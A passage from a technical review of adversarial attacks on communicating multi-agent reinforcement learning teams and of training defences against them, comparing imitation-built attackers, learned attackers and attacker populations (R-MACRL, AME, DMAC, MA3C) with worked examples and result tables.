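where $\hat\pi_j$ is the clone of robot $j$, $v_j$ its observation and $m_j$ the messages it receives. An action to which the clone gives a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. The attacker thus earns more when the robots behave unusually. It learned from the recordings which bits to flip in each 16-bit message, using the clones to predict how the robots would respond, and it paid a penalty for every flip.

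On small physical robots, the attack did more harm than flipping the same number of bits at random. In a chase where the capturing robots depend entirely on messages, their average reward was −0.71 under the attack and −0.18 under random flips. In a game where one agent tells another which coloured goal to visit, the figures were −0.43 and −0.21. Each comparison used three episodes. The paper's headline figure is a 201 per cent reduction in reward relative to random flips, but this is a ratio between numbers close to zero, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

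An attacker rewarded for making a team act unusually does not need to know the team's goal, but unusual actions are not always harmful. Standen and colleagues found that forcing a team to change its actions sometimes improved its score, and the attacker of Wu and colleagues would be rewarded for those changes too. This reward works best against a well-trained team, because such a team has few better actions available.

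A stand-in may not be necessary. Andam and colleagues compared a stand-in attack with their Misalign attack, which needs the agents' observations but not their actions. Misalign trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then perturbs the observations to maximize the prediction error, so the agents no longer share a consistent picture. In five of six StarCraft scenarios, Misalign did more damage than the stand-in attack at many budgets. In six of ten food-gathering tasks, either Misalign or an attack that could not read the observations matched or beat the stand-in attack. A stand-in trained on more than 5,000 steps might have done better, but Misalign was effective with 1,000.

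### How small copying errors grow

A perfect clone does only as much damage on average as the attackers it copies. If the recorded attackers cut a team's return from 10 to 6 on average, the clone also cuts it to 6, even if the best of them cut it to 2. The designer can train on the best recordings alone, but that leaves less data and still doesn't train the clone to find an attack that cuts the return to 1. Training an attacker to do more damage than the recorded ones requires some measure of damage, such as the reward in reinforcement learning, which plain copying lacks.

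An imperfect clone can do much worse than the attacker it imitates. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the clone's losses can grow with the square of the episode's length. To see why, suppose an episode has $T$ steps and the clone's loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the probability that, in situations from the recordings, the clone chooses differently from the recorded attacker at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $e_t$ over the episode.

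Until its first mistake, the clone is in the same situations as the attacker it copies. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After it, the clone may be in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at that step and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

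Suppose a cloned attacker has to time its false messages to the robots' movements, chooses wrongly on 1 per cent of steps, and never recovers its timing after a mistake. It wastes 2.0 steps on average in an episode of 20 steps, and 37 in an episode of 100, which is about 19 times as many in an episode five times as long. The bound gives 4 and 100 steps, since it ignores the chance that an earlier mistake has already happened. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the average waste in the longer episode to 4.9 steps.

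Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do produce quadratic growth, so no general proof can remove it. They also show that it disappears if a single mistake adds at most a fixed amount $u$ to the total cost. The extra cost over $T$ steps is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the clone itself reaches. With $u=3$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 3 steps out of 100.

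Their algorithm, DAgger, lowers the error rate in those situations. It runs the clone, queries the original expert for the action it would have taken in each situation the clone reached, adds those actions to the dataset and trains again. Designers can do this when copying their own team because they can still query it. They usually can't query recorded attackers, so DAgger is rarely an option for clones of them, even though these clones act on their own and need it most.

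Whether a stand-in's errors compound depends on how the attacker uses it. AdapAM queries its stand-in at every step with the victim's real observation, so an error wastes one attempt and does not feed into the next. If an attacker practises against a simulated team for whole episodes, the simulated team can drift away from the real one, just as a cloned attacker can drift from the attacker it imitates. Either way, a stand-in trained only on normal play is least reliable after an attack has begun to work, because the team is then in situations that are rare in normal play.

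### When the team changes

A stand-in copies the team as it was when recorded. Training a defender changes the team, so the copy gradually goes out of date. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) illustrates the danger with rock-paper-scissors. An attacker trained against a player who always chooses rock learns to choose paper and wins every time, but it loses every time if the player switches to scissors.

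An outdated stand-in can also make a defender look safer than it is. Return to the car at the junction, which drives when an attacker with a budget of 1 changes its message from $(1,-1)$ to $(0.4,-0.2)$. Suppose the attacker found this change on a perfect stand-in, and training on it gives the car a new margin in favour of waiting:

$$d'(m) = 0.8\,m_1 - 0.2\,m_2 - 0.3.$$

The old attack now gives $0.32 + 0.04 - 0.3 = 0.06$, so the car waits and the defence seems to have worked. But an attacker using a fresh copy of the car would find the message $(0.03, -0.76)$, which is within the same budget and gives a margin of about −0.12, so the car would drive again.

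To keep the attack effective, the designer can record the team again and retrain the stand-in after every few updates. When the designer has the team's weights, it is simpler to compute attacks directly on the current network, as Tu and colleagues did.

### Imitation-built attackers as training partners

The AdapAM study and the study by Wu and colleagues measure the damage their attacks do to teams that have finished training, but neither trains a defender on those attacks. None of the studies cited here compares a communicating team trained on attacks built by imitation with one trained on learned attacks, using the same budget for both.

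Bui and colleagues made the nearest comparison, in simulated two-player physical contests with no messages. They trained attackers by reinforcement learning and gave some of them an added network that imitated the victim and predicted its next move. They then retrained victims against a mixture of each new attacker and an older baseline attacker.

In the game Kick And Defend, the victim retrained against an attacker with a predictor beat the baseline attacker in 87 per cent of matches. The victim retrained against APL, the stronger of two earlier learned attackers without a predictor, won 70 per cent. The figures were 71 and 63 per cent in You Shall Not Pass, and 94 and 79 per cent in Sumo Humans. In Sumo Ants, where draws are common, the predictor made almost no difference, with figures of 29 and 30 per cent.

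Every victim had already faced the baseline attacker during retraining, so these figures don't measure robustness to an unfamiliar one. Bui and colleagues also tested the victims against an enhanced version of their own attacker. The victim that had trained with the basic predictor won 82 per cent of its Kick And Defend matches, against 52 per cent for the victim that had trained with APL. But the enhanced attacker also uses a predictor, which may favour the victim that had trained against one. In all of these experiments, imitation helped an attacker that was already learning by reinforcement. The results therefore support adding a model of the victim to a learned attacker, but they provide no evidence that a copied attacker could replace a learned one.

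## The case for attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs no recordings or list of known attacks, because it learns by trial and error and can find weaknesses that nobody thought of. If it keeps learning while the team does, its attacks change whenever the defence changes. This adaptation matters even when the designer knows every possible attack, as a small game shows.

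### Two defences and two attacks

Suppose a team has two defences, D1 and D2, and an attacker has two attacks, A1 and A2. The team's expected return depends on both choices.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 9 | 3 |
| D2 | 4 | 8 |

A designer who trains only on A1 chooses D1, because it returns 9 against A1 and D2 returns 4. If the attacker then switches to A2, the return falls to 3. Choosing D2 instead raises the worst case only to 4.

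The team can guarantee more by drawing its defence at random before each episode. If it plays D1 with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$9p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 5p \ \text{ against A1}, \qquad 3p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 5p \ \text{ against A2}.$$

Raising $p$ increases the team's expected return against A1 and reduces it against A2, so the lower of the two returns is highest where they are equal. Setting $4 + 5p = 8 - 5p$ gives $p = 0.4$, and the team's expected return is then 6 against either attack. This works only if the attacker has to choose its attack before it can tell which defence the team drew. An attacker that could see the draw would reduce the expected return to $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 = 3.6$.

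A fixed training set that contains both attacks does not solve the problem. If 60 per cent of the examples are A1, D1 averages $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 3 = 6.6$ and D2 averages 5.6, so training selects D1, and the worst case is still 3, against A2. With 40 per cent A1, training selects D2. At half, D1, D2 and any mixture of them all average 6, so training does not favour any of them. Training against an attacker that responds to the team works better, because A2 becomes the more damaging attack as soon as the team relies too much on D1.

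If the team and the attacker only take turns training, however, they cycle through the same policies. When the team starts with D1, the attacker learns A2, the team answers with D2, the attacker returns to A1, and the team returns to D1. Each time the team trains, its return rises by 5, and the next attack removes the gain. To reach the mixture, the designer has to keep the earlier policies and train against them too.

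### Planning over a whole episode

Both attacks in the game are known in advance, but somebody has to find the attacks on a real team. The most harmful one may be a sequence of messages that each do little damage alone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, studied this problem for single agents whose observations an attacker alters. To the attacker, a finished agent is simply part of the environment. The attacker picks an altered observation, the agent reacts to it, the world moves on, and the attacker receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and its solution is the most harmful attack within the budget. That attack holds the agent to the value

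$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

where $B(s)$ contains the observations that the attacker may substitute in state $s$, $r$ is the agent's reward and $s'$ is the next state. An attack that judges each step alone ignores the term $\gamma V(s')$. Such an attack would choose a lie that costs the agent 3 now over one that costs 1 now and 6 later.

The attacker learns by running the agent and observing what happens, so it doesn't need access to the agent's gradients. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward was 5,687 without attacks and 5,261 under random noise. The strongest earlier attack left the robot barely moving, which cut the average reward to 268. The learned attacker made the robot walk the wrong way, which cut it to −872.

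Some of these weaknesses exist even without a neural network. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an exact lookup table instead of a network. The attacker could still drive the agent into the same trap repeatedly by reporting a neighbouring square as the agent's position. An agent with a little memory avoided nearly all of the harm. A designer who only looked for places where a network overreacts to small changes would have missed this weakness.

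Zhang and colleagues then trained agents and attackers in alternation. They tested the agents against six kinds of attack, including random noise, gradient attacks and newly trained attackers, and reported the agents' lowest reward under any of the six.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Gradient attacks | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
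| Learned attacker | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Smoothness penalty, no attacker | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker, memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Training with a learned attacker beat training with gradient attacks on all four robots. But a penalty that discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes did even better, and it needs no attacker during training. According to the paper's text, the learned attacker beat the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's own figures contradict this. Combining the two did best on all four robots, so the learned attacker seems to provide some benefit that the penalty alone does not.

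Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out that messages are part of an agent's input, so the same reasoning covers false messages. The guarantee of finding the worst attack is harder to extend, because agents in a team often have memory and an attacker that has taken over one member sees only part of the state.

### An attacker that lies and a filter that repairs

Xue and colleagues brought the argument to communicating teams. Their attacker takes over the messages of one randomly chosen agent and adds a disturbance to each. The attacker's network reads the agent's own history, the messages it has received and the message it was about to send. In simplified form, the attacker's policy $\xi$ solves

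$$\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert m' - m \rVert^2\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $m$ the honest message and $m'$ the false one. The second term is a penalty on conspicuous changes, which replaces the strict budget $\varepsilon$. Xue and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, so changing one number by 2 costs the attacker only 0.004. In the example that they show, the false messages look quite different from the honest ones, so the penalty did not keep the changes small.

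Their defence is a message filter with two parts. A detector gives each message a probability of being false and flags messages at random according to those probabilities. A reconstructor then replaces each flagged message with its estimate of the original. During training, the designer knows which messages are false and what the originals were, so both parts can learn from correct answers. The detector also learns from the team's return. The reconstructor is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm. Both parts were necessary, since the team did not recover when the filter inserted random messages instead of reconstructed ones, or when it picked at random which agent's message to repair.

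The main test was a hunting game in which three predators chase six prey on a 7 by 7 grid. Each predator sees only the squares next to it, and a catch needs at least two predators. The team earns 10 for each catch and, in the harder version, loses 0.5 for each failed attempt. The predators used CommNet, which gives each agent the average of everyone's messages from the previous step.

At the start of training, the attacker sent effectively random noise, and the team's return hardly changed. By the end, the return had fallen by 40 per cent in the easier version and 33 per cent in the harder one. Xue and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained the filter, which brought the return back almost to its original level. Finally, they froze the filter and trained the attacker again, and the return fell by about 30 per cent in the easier version and 20 per cent in the harder one.

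The filter therefore gave much less protection than the test against the old attacker suggested. It may still have been useful, since the second falls were smaller than the first, but that comparison depends on how long each attacker trained.

A filter could fail in this way in the example of the robots in the corridors. Suppose the attacker always subtracts 2 from the farthest robot's distance, so that 8 arrives as 6. A filter can learn to add 2 and restore the 8. If the attacker starts adding 2 instead, 10 arrives and the filter turns it into 12. The nearest robot then waits nine steps instead of five, a larger error than it would have made without the filter. Xue and colleagues do not analyse what their filter learned, but their reconstructor repairs each message separately, so it can't compare one agent's report with another's.

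Results on other tasks were similar but less clear. At a simple traffic junction, cars using the TarMAC method succeeded in 99.9 per cent of runs without an attack, 87.2 per cent under attack and 96.4 per cent with the filter. At a larger junction the figures were 94.9, 88.8 and 93.2 per cent, but the last two have margins of error of 7 to 8 points, so the filter's benefit there is uncertain. In StarCraft, a retrained attacker again cut the win rate of a team that the filter had protected.

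### Adding the best response

A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent. In the game above, A2 is the attacker's best response to D1. The double oracle algorithm builds a table of strategies by adding best responses one at a time, and it works on the example as follows:

1. The table starts with D1 and A1, where the team earns 9.
2. The attacker's best response to D1 is A2, which joins the table. The defender's best response to A1 is D1, which is already there. The attacker now prefers A2, which holds the team to 3.
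3. The defender's best response to A2 is D2. Adding it completes the two-by-two table.
4. Solving the table gives the team its mixture of 0.4 and 0.6, while the attacker plays each attack half the time. Neither side can improve on this, so the algorithm stops with a return of 6.

For a larger table, let $U_{ij}$ be the team's return when defence $i$ meets attack $j$. The best mixture plays defence $i$ with the probability $x_i$ that solves

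$$\max_{x,\,v}\ v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i U_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every attack } j,$$

where the $x_i$ are not negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the double oracle to games whose strategies are neural networks. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses reinforcement learning to search for the best response, because it cannot be looked up. Each new policy trains against opponents drawn from the other side's current mixture. After training, the program plays the new policy against every stored opponent, adds the missing returns to the table and solves it again. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulated games as the part of the method that takes the most computation.

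Keeping the old policies prevents the endless circling in the two-player example. If the attacker drops A1 because the team has moved to D1, A1 stays in the table, and the solver will select it when it becomes useful again. Researchers still use the method. *UC-PSRO* (2026), for example, grows populations for both sides of a simulated swarm conflict and solves each table by linear programming.

The double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither side can improve on, if every response is the best one. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) explains that responses within $\epsilon$ of the best still give an approximate equilibrium, but that deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee responses that close. It produces an "empirical equilibrium", in which neither side has found an improvement. If a third attack would hold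 the mixture of D1 and D2 to a return of 5, but the attacker's training never found it, the procedure would stop and report a return of 6.

Another weakness, according to Lanctot and colleagues, is that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may do badly in situations those opponents never create. They therefore give every stored opponent at least a small chance of being drawn, even if the solver would assign it none. This helps only with attackers already in the table, so some researchers build more varied attacker populations.

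### How much R-MACRL gains

Xue and colleagues built R-MACRL from these parts. It stores message filters as defences and attacker networks as attacks, and its finished defender is a mixture of filters. They compared R-MACRL with a single filter on the same tasks. The table shows the agent team's expected return under attack (higher is better), with 95 per cent confidence intervals over five training runs.

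| Task | R-MACRL | Single filter | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, no penalty | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 2.5% |
| Hunting, penalty of 0.5 | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 10.9% |
| Simple traffic junction | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 | 3.8% |
| Larger traffic junction | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 | 4.8% |
| StarCraft 3bane_vs_hM | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 9.2% |
| StarCraft 1o_2r_vs_4r | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 8.4% |

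R-MACRL did better on every task, and none of the intervals overlap. But half of the gains are below 5 per cent, which is small for a method that trains many networks instead of two.

R-MACRL's advantage over the single filter was less certain with two malicious agents. R-MACRL scored 41.64 ± 1.90 against the filter's 41.25 ± 1.21 in the easier hunting game, and 36.83 ± 1.71 against 35.27 ± 0.66 in the harder one, so the intervals overlap in both. The two attackers also worked separately, though a coordinated pair could be more dangerous. Xue and colleagues assumed that malicious agents would not communicate with each other for fear of discovery.

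Xue and colleagues also don't report the most important test, which would train a new attacker against the finished R-MACRL defender, even though they showed that a retrained attacker could get past the single filter. They don't specify which attackers each defender faced in the comparison. The results suggest that training against several learned attackers helps, but they don't show how far a new attacker could lower the return.

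### A case where the learned attacker did not help

Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained agents and learned attackers in alternation and found that the agents were no more robust than agents with no defence. In one task, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell each other where they have seen it. In another, ten distributors share information about customer demand. During training, two of the messages reaching the agent under attack were false. Under strong attacks, an agent trained in alternation with an attacker sometimes did worse than one that received no messages.

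They suggest three reasons: there were many agents, the victim didn't know which messages were false, and the attacker could change those messages beyond recognition. The training schedule may also have contributed. In the food task, the attacker and the victim took turns training for 200 rounds against the other's latest version, the same arrangement that leads to cycling in the two-by-two game. In the distribution task, each turn after the first was only a tenth as long as the initial training.

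Their own defence, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), uses no attacker in training. The agent learns to act on two randomly chosen messages at a time. Once deployed, it works out an action for every possible pair and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous. An agent in the food task receives eight messages, which make 28 pairs. If two messages are false, the other six still make 15 pairs, a majority. With groups of three, only 20 of 56 would be free of false messages. Agents using AME earned about as much reward with one or two false messages as with none.

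Where honest messages overlap enough for a vote to work, voting protects the team against any attacker within the limit, including ones that no training run would find. This is a serious objection to relying on learned attackers alone.

Learned opponents have worked better elsewhere. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents to cope with free-riders, teammates that exploit the others' cooperation. It then trained a new free-rider against each finished team and measured how much it could gain, on a scale where values near 1 mean that free-riding brings little benefit. Teams that had trained with learned free-riders scored about 1.2 to 1.5, while a baseline with a static adversary scored 1.8 to 2.2. These free-riders do harm through their actions rather than false messages, but the test is demanding because each team faces a new opponent trained specifically against it.

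### Learning which channels to cut

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* presents DMAC, a channel-masking method. With the communication method T2MAC, 30 per cent of the channels carried nearly 70 per cent of the traffic, so deleting messages at random would mostly affect channels that hardly matter.

The attacker has one decision-maker for each pair of agents, so a team of nine needs 36. At each step, every decision-maker reads what its two agents observe, together with a summary of their neighbours' positions and condition, and either leaves the channel open or closes it. While the attacker trains, the team stays fixed. The attacker's objective is

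$$\max\ \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t \left(w_1 r_t + w_2 k_t\right) + c},$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $k_t$ the number of closed channels, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The attacker scores highest when it ruins the team's performance by closing few channels. Suppose both weights are 1, and ignore $c$ and discounting. Closing two channels and leaving the team with a reward of 8 scores $1/10$. Closing three and leaving it with 5 scores $1/8$, which is better. Closing six for the same result scores only $1/11$.

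When rewards can be negative, the formula can give the attacker a higher score for an outcome that is better for the team. A total of −10 in the denominator gives a score of −0.1, while a total of 2 gives 0.5. Shifting all rewards above zero would avoid this.

Once the attacker is trained, it closes channels while the team retrains its communication policy, which forces the agents to find other routes for their information. The tests used two communication methods, T2MAC and I2C, on a StarCraft battle with nine agents, a navigation task with seven, a traffic junction with ten and a hunting game with eight. The baselines were AME and R-MACRL. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the team completed its task while a learned attacker altered the agents' messages.

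| Method | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic | Hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| T2MAC with R-MACRL | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| T2MAC with AME | 37.6 | 42.4 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| T2MAC with DMAC | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| I2C | 22.4 | 24.3 | 37.7 | 32.5 |
| I2C with R-MACRL | 29.6 | 30.1 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| I2C with AME | 33.9 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 37.2 |
| I2C with DMAC | 58.3 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 62.5 |

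DMAC raised the success rate by 25 to 36 percentage points. It trained the agents on missing messages but also helped against altered ones, which suggests that the agents depended less on any single channel. Traffic did become more even. In StarCraft, the standard deviation of channel use under T2MAC fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average use hardly changed. Performance without attacks also improved in every case, for example from 81.2 to 83.7 per cent for T2MAC in StarCraft.

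R-MACRL gained between 0.3 and 9.7 points. The DMAC paper describes R-MACRL only as a two-stage message filter, so it is unclear whether the comparison included the population of attackers and filters that distinguishes it from a single filter.

The learned attacker in these tests was not much stronger than random noise. In StarCraft, undefended T2MAC's success rate fell to 27.8 per cent under the learned attacker and 32.1 per cent under random messages. At the traffic junction, random messages did slightly more damage than the learned attacker. Learned attackers did far more damage than random noise in Yuan and colleagues' Hallway test, so a stronger attacker might have reduced DMAC's lead in these tests.

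DMAC also supports only part of the case for learned attackers. Its attacker finds weak points that a designer would struggle to list, but the paper describes a single round of training, first for the attacker and then for the team. It does not show what happens if the attacker then trains again to find the channels that have since become important.

### The limits of what an attacker searches for

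An attacker that learns from the team's reward can still overlook ways for the team to fail. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attackers built to lower a team's estimated value miss breakdowns in how the agents depend on one another. Their attacker splits the team into two groups and hides the parts of each observation that reveal most about the other group's actions. It also changes actions so that the groups influence each other less. Teams trained against this attacker were more robust than teams trained with earlier methods, even when some agents were missing. The attacks disturb observations and actions rather than messages, but hiding what one group can see of the other has much the same effect as closing a communication channel between them.

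The team may also adapt to the particular attacker it meets in training, a risk that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes for single agents trained in alternation with one adversary. Further rounds of training do not necessarily remove this risk. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to protect Go programs that play far better than any human but lose to simple adversarial strategies. They trained the programs on hand-constructed positions, and also against a series of learned adversaries. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defence. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the "cyclic" strategy that had beaten the programs before.

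## Whether one learned attacker is enough

A team that trains against one learned attacker may become robust to attacks in general, or it may only learn to beat that attacker. Its return rises during training in both cases, so the two outcomes are hard to tell apart until the team faces an attacker it did not train against.

### A robot in a crosswind

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a robot that tries to walk east while an attacker supplies a sideways wind. If the attacker settles on a wind of strength 1 from the north, the robot learns to push north with the same strength and walks straight. If the wind then comes from the south, it adds to the robot's own push for a total force of 2, and the robot does worse than one that never learned to push. The message filter that learned to add 2 to every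 distance would fail in the same way.

Random gusts don't prepare the robot for a steady wind either, because they cancel out over time and the robot can mostly ignore them. To learn that a strong wind may come from either side, it has to train against at least two attackers without knowing which one it will face.

Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP, trains each robot against several attackers. It gives the attackers different random starting weights, picks one at random for each episode, and updates each attacker only on the episodes it played. No rule forces the attackers to differ, but if the robot becomes too good at resisting one of them, another can gain by pushing in a different direction.

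They tried this on three simulated robots, with attackers that added a limited push to the robot's motor commands. They swapped attackers between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Robots trained with one attacker did well against their own attacker and very badly against the others. Robots trained with three attackers mostly kept their reward after the swap. However, each of those three attackers had trained in only a third of the episodes, so the attackers may simply have been weaker.

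A separate test avoids that problem by changing the friction of individual body parts, which no attacker had done. The table gives the average reward in this test over ten training runs.

| Training | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One attacker | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three attackers | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five attackers | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
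| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against several attackers clearly improved robustness more than training against one on Hopper and Half Cheetah, but made little difference on Ant. On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven attackers and found that robustness peaked at about three, possibly because each additional attacker left less training for the others.

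The last row is a fixed perturbation, and it did best on two of the three robots. On Half Cheetah it did worse than no adversarial training, because the robot specialized in slippery ground and did worse on everything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues chose a different range of friction values, random training did best on Half Cheetah too, at least on changes drawn from ranges like those it had trained on. Fixed perturbations can therefore beat learned attackers when the designer knows what will vary and picks a suitable range, which the attackers did not need.

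### How MA3C builds a population

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues extended the use of attacker populations to communicating teams with a method called MA3C, which adds a rule to keep the attackers different from one another.

MA3C first makes each attacker easier to train by splitting the attack among several virtual attackers, one for each sender. In a team of $N$ agents that all send messages to one another, there are $N(N-1)$ channels. With ten agents and 20 numbers per message, a single attacking network would have to choose $90 \times 20 = 1{,}800$ numbers at every step. Each of MA3C's ten virtual attackers takes its sender's observation as input and chooses only the 180 numbers to add to that sender's nine outgoing messages.

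The virtual attackers, which together count as one attacker in the population, all receive the negative of the team's reward, so they learn to cooperate. During training, a shared network called a critic takes the full state and all the perturbations as input and estimates how much damage the perturbations will do together. On the two tasks where Yuan and colleagues compared the designs, the cooperating attackers did more damage than a single network with the same limit of 500,000 training samples.

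The next step is to measure how different two attackers are. Comparing the numbers they add to messages could mislead, since very different numbers may have the same effect on the team. MA3C compares the team's behaviour instead. It records $m = 10$ episodes $\tau_j^k$ under attacker $j$, turns each into a list of numbers with an encoder network $f$, and takes the average:

$$z_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(\tau_j^k).$$

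To make this description informative, MA3C trains the encoder together with a second network $g$, which uses $z_j$ and the current state $s_t$ to predict the next state. Training reduces the total squared error

$$\sum_t \lVert s_{t+1} - g(z_j, s_t)\rVert^2.$$

Suppose one attacker makes a robot wander off and another makes it stand still. The same current state then leads to two different next states, and the predictor can get both right only if the attackers have different descriptions.

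MA3C keeps a population of 20 attackers. At each update it trains a quarter of them further against the current team and compares each resulting attacker with its nearest neighbour in the population. If the distance between their descriptions exceeds a threshold, the new attacker joins and the oldest leaves. Otherwise MA3C keeps whichever of the two does more damage.

Suppose three attackers have the one-number descriptions 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, listed from oldest to newest, and the threshold is 0.25. A new attacker at 1.3 is 0.4 away from the nearest one, at 0.9, so it replaces the oldest attacker, at 0.1, even if the oldest is the strongest. A new attacker at 0.6 is only 0.1 away from the one at 0.5, so only the stronger of those two stays.

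The team then trains against an attacker drawn at random for each episode, after which MA3C updates the population again. The number of rounds ranged from 6 to 30, depending on the task. When the oldest attacker is removed, the team may forget how to resist its attack, and the cycling in the two-by-two game could return. PSRO avoids this risk by storing every policy.

The attackers found different ways to cause harm. On one StarCraft map, a scouting unit tells two fighters where the enemy is. One attacker made a fighter wander off, leaving the other to fight alone, while another falsified the scout's reports and sent both fighters to the wrong place.

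### Five ways to train the same team

Yuan and colleagues compared MA3C with four other ways of training a team: no adversarial training, random noise, one learned attacker, and a population without the distance rule, which is close to RAP. They strengthened the single attacker by storing its past versions and training the team against all of them.

The tasks were two versions of Hallway (one with two corridors of length 6, the other with three of lengths 4, 5 and 9), two StarCraft maps, and two versions of Gold Panner. In Gold Panner, three agents must gather at a piece of gold that only one of them can see at the start. The table gives each team's success rate without attacks, then under random noise.

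| Task | No adversarial training | Random noise | One attacker and past versions | Population without distance rule | MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 6-6 | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.91 |
| Hallway 4-5-9 | 1.00 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.97 / 0.79 |
| StarCraft 1o_2r_vs_4r | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
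| StarCraft 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| Gold Panner, 4 regions | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gold Panner, 9 regions | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.80 |

The next table gives success rates against trained attackers that none of the teams had met, with standard deviations.

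| Task | No adversarial training | Random noise | One attacker and past versions | Population without distance rule | MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 6-6 | 0.09 ± 0.19 | 0.61 ± 0.37 | 0.63 ± 0.42 | 0.57 ± 0.39 | 0.91 ± 0.22 |
| Hallway 4-5-9 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.88 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| StarCraft 1o_2r_vs_4r | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
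| StarCraft 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Gold Panner, 4 regions | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.13 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| Gold Panner, 9 regions | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.11 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

The results in Hallway 4-5-9 strongly favor learned attackers. Against the unseen attackers, the team's success rate was 0.13 after training with noise, 0.88 after training with one learned attacker, and 0.98 after training with MA3C. Training with one attacker also worked far better than training with noise in Gold Panner.

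On the first StarCraft map the order is reversed. Noise training reached 0.51, while training with one attacker reached only 0.28, about the same as no adversarial training. The team had apparently learned to resist little besides the attacker it trained against. The second StarCraft map provides little evidence about any method, because even the team without adversarial training lost only 0.06 under attack.

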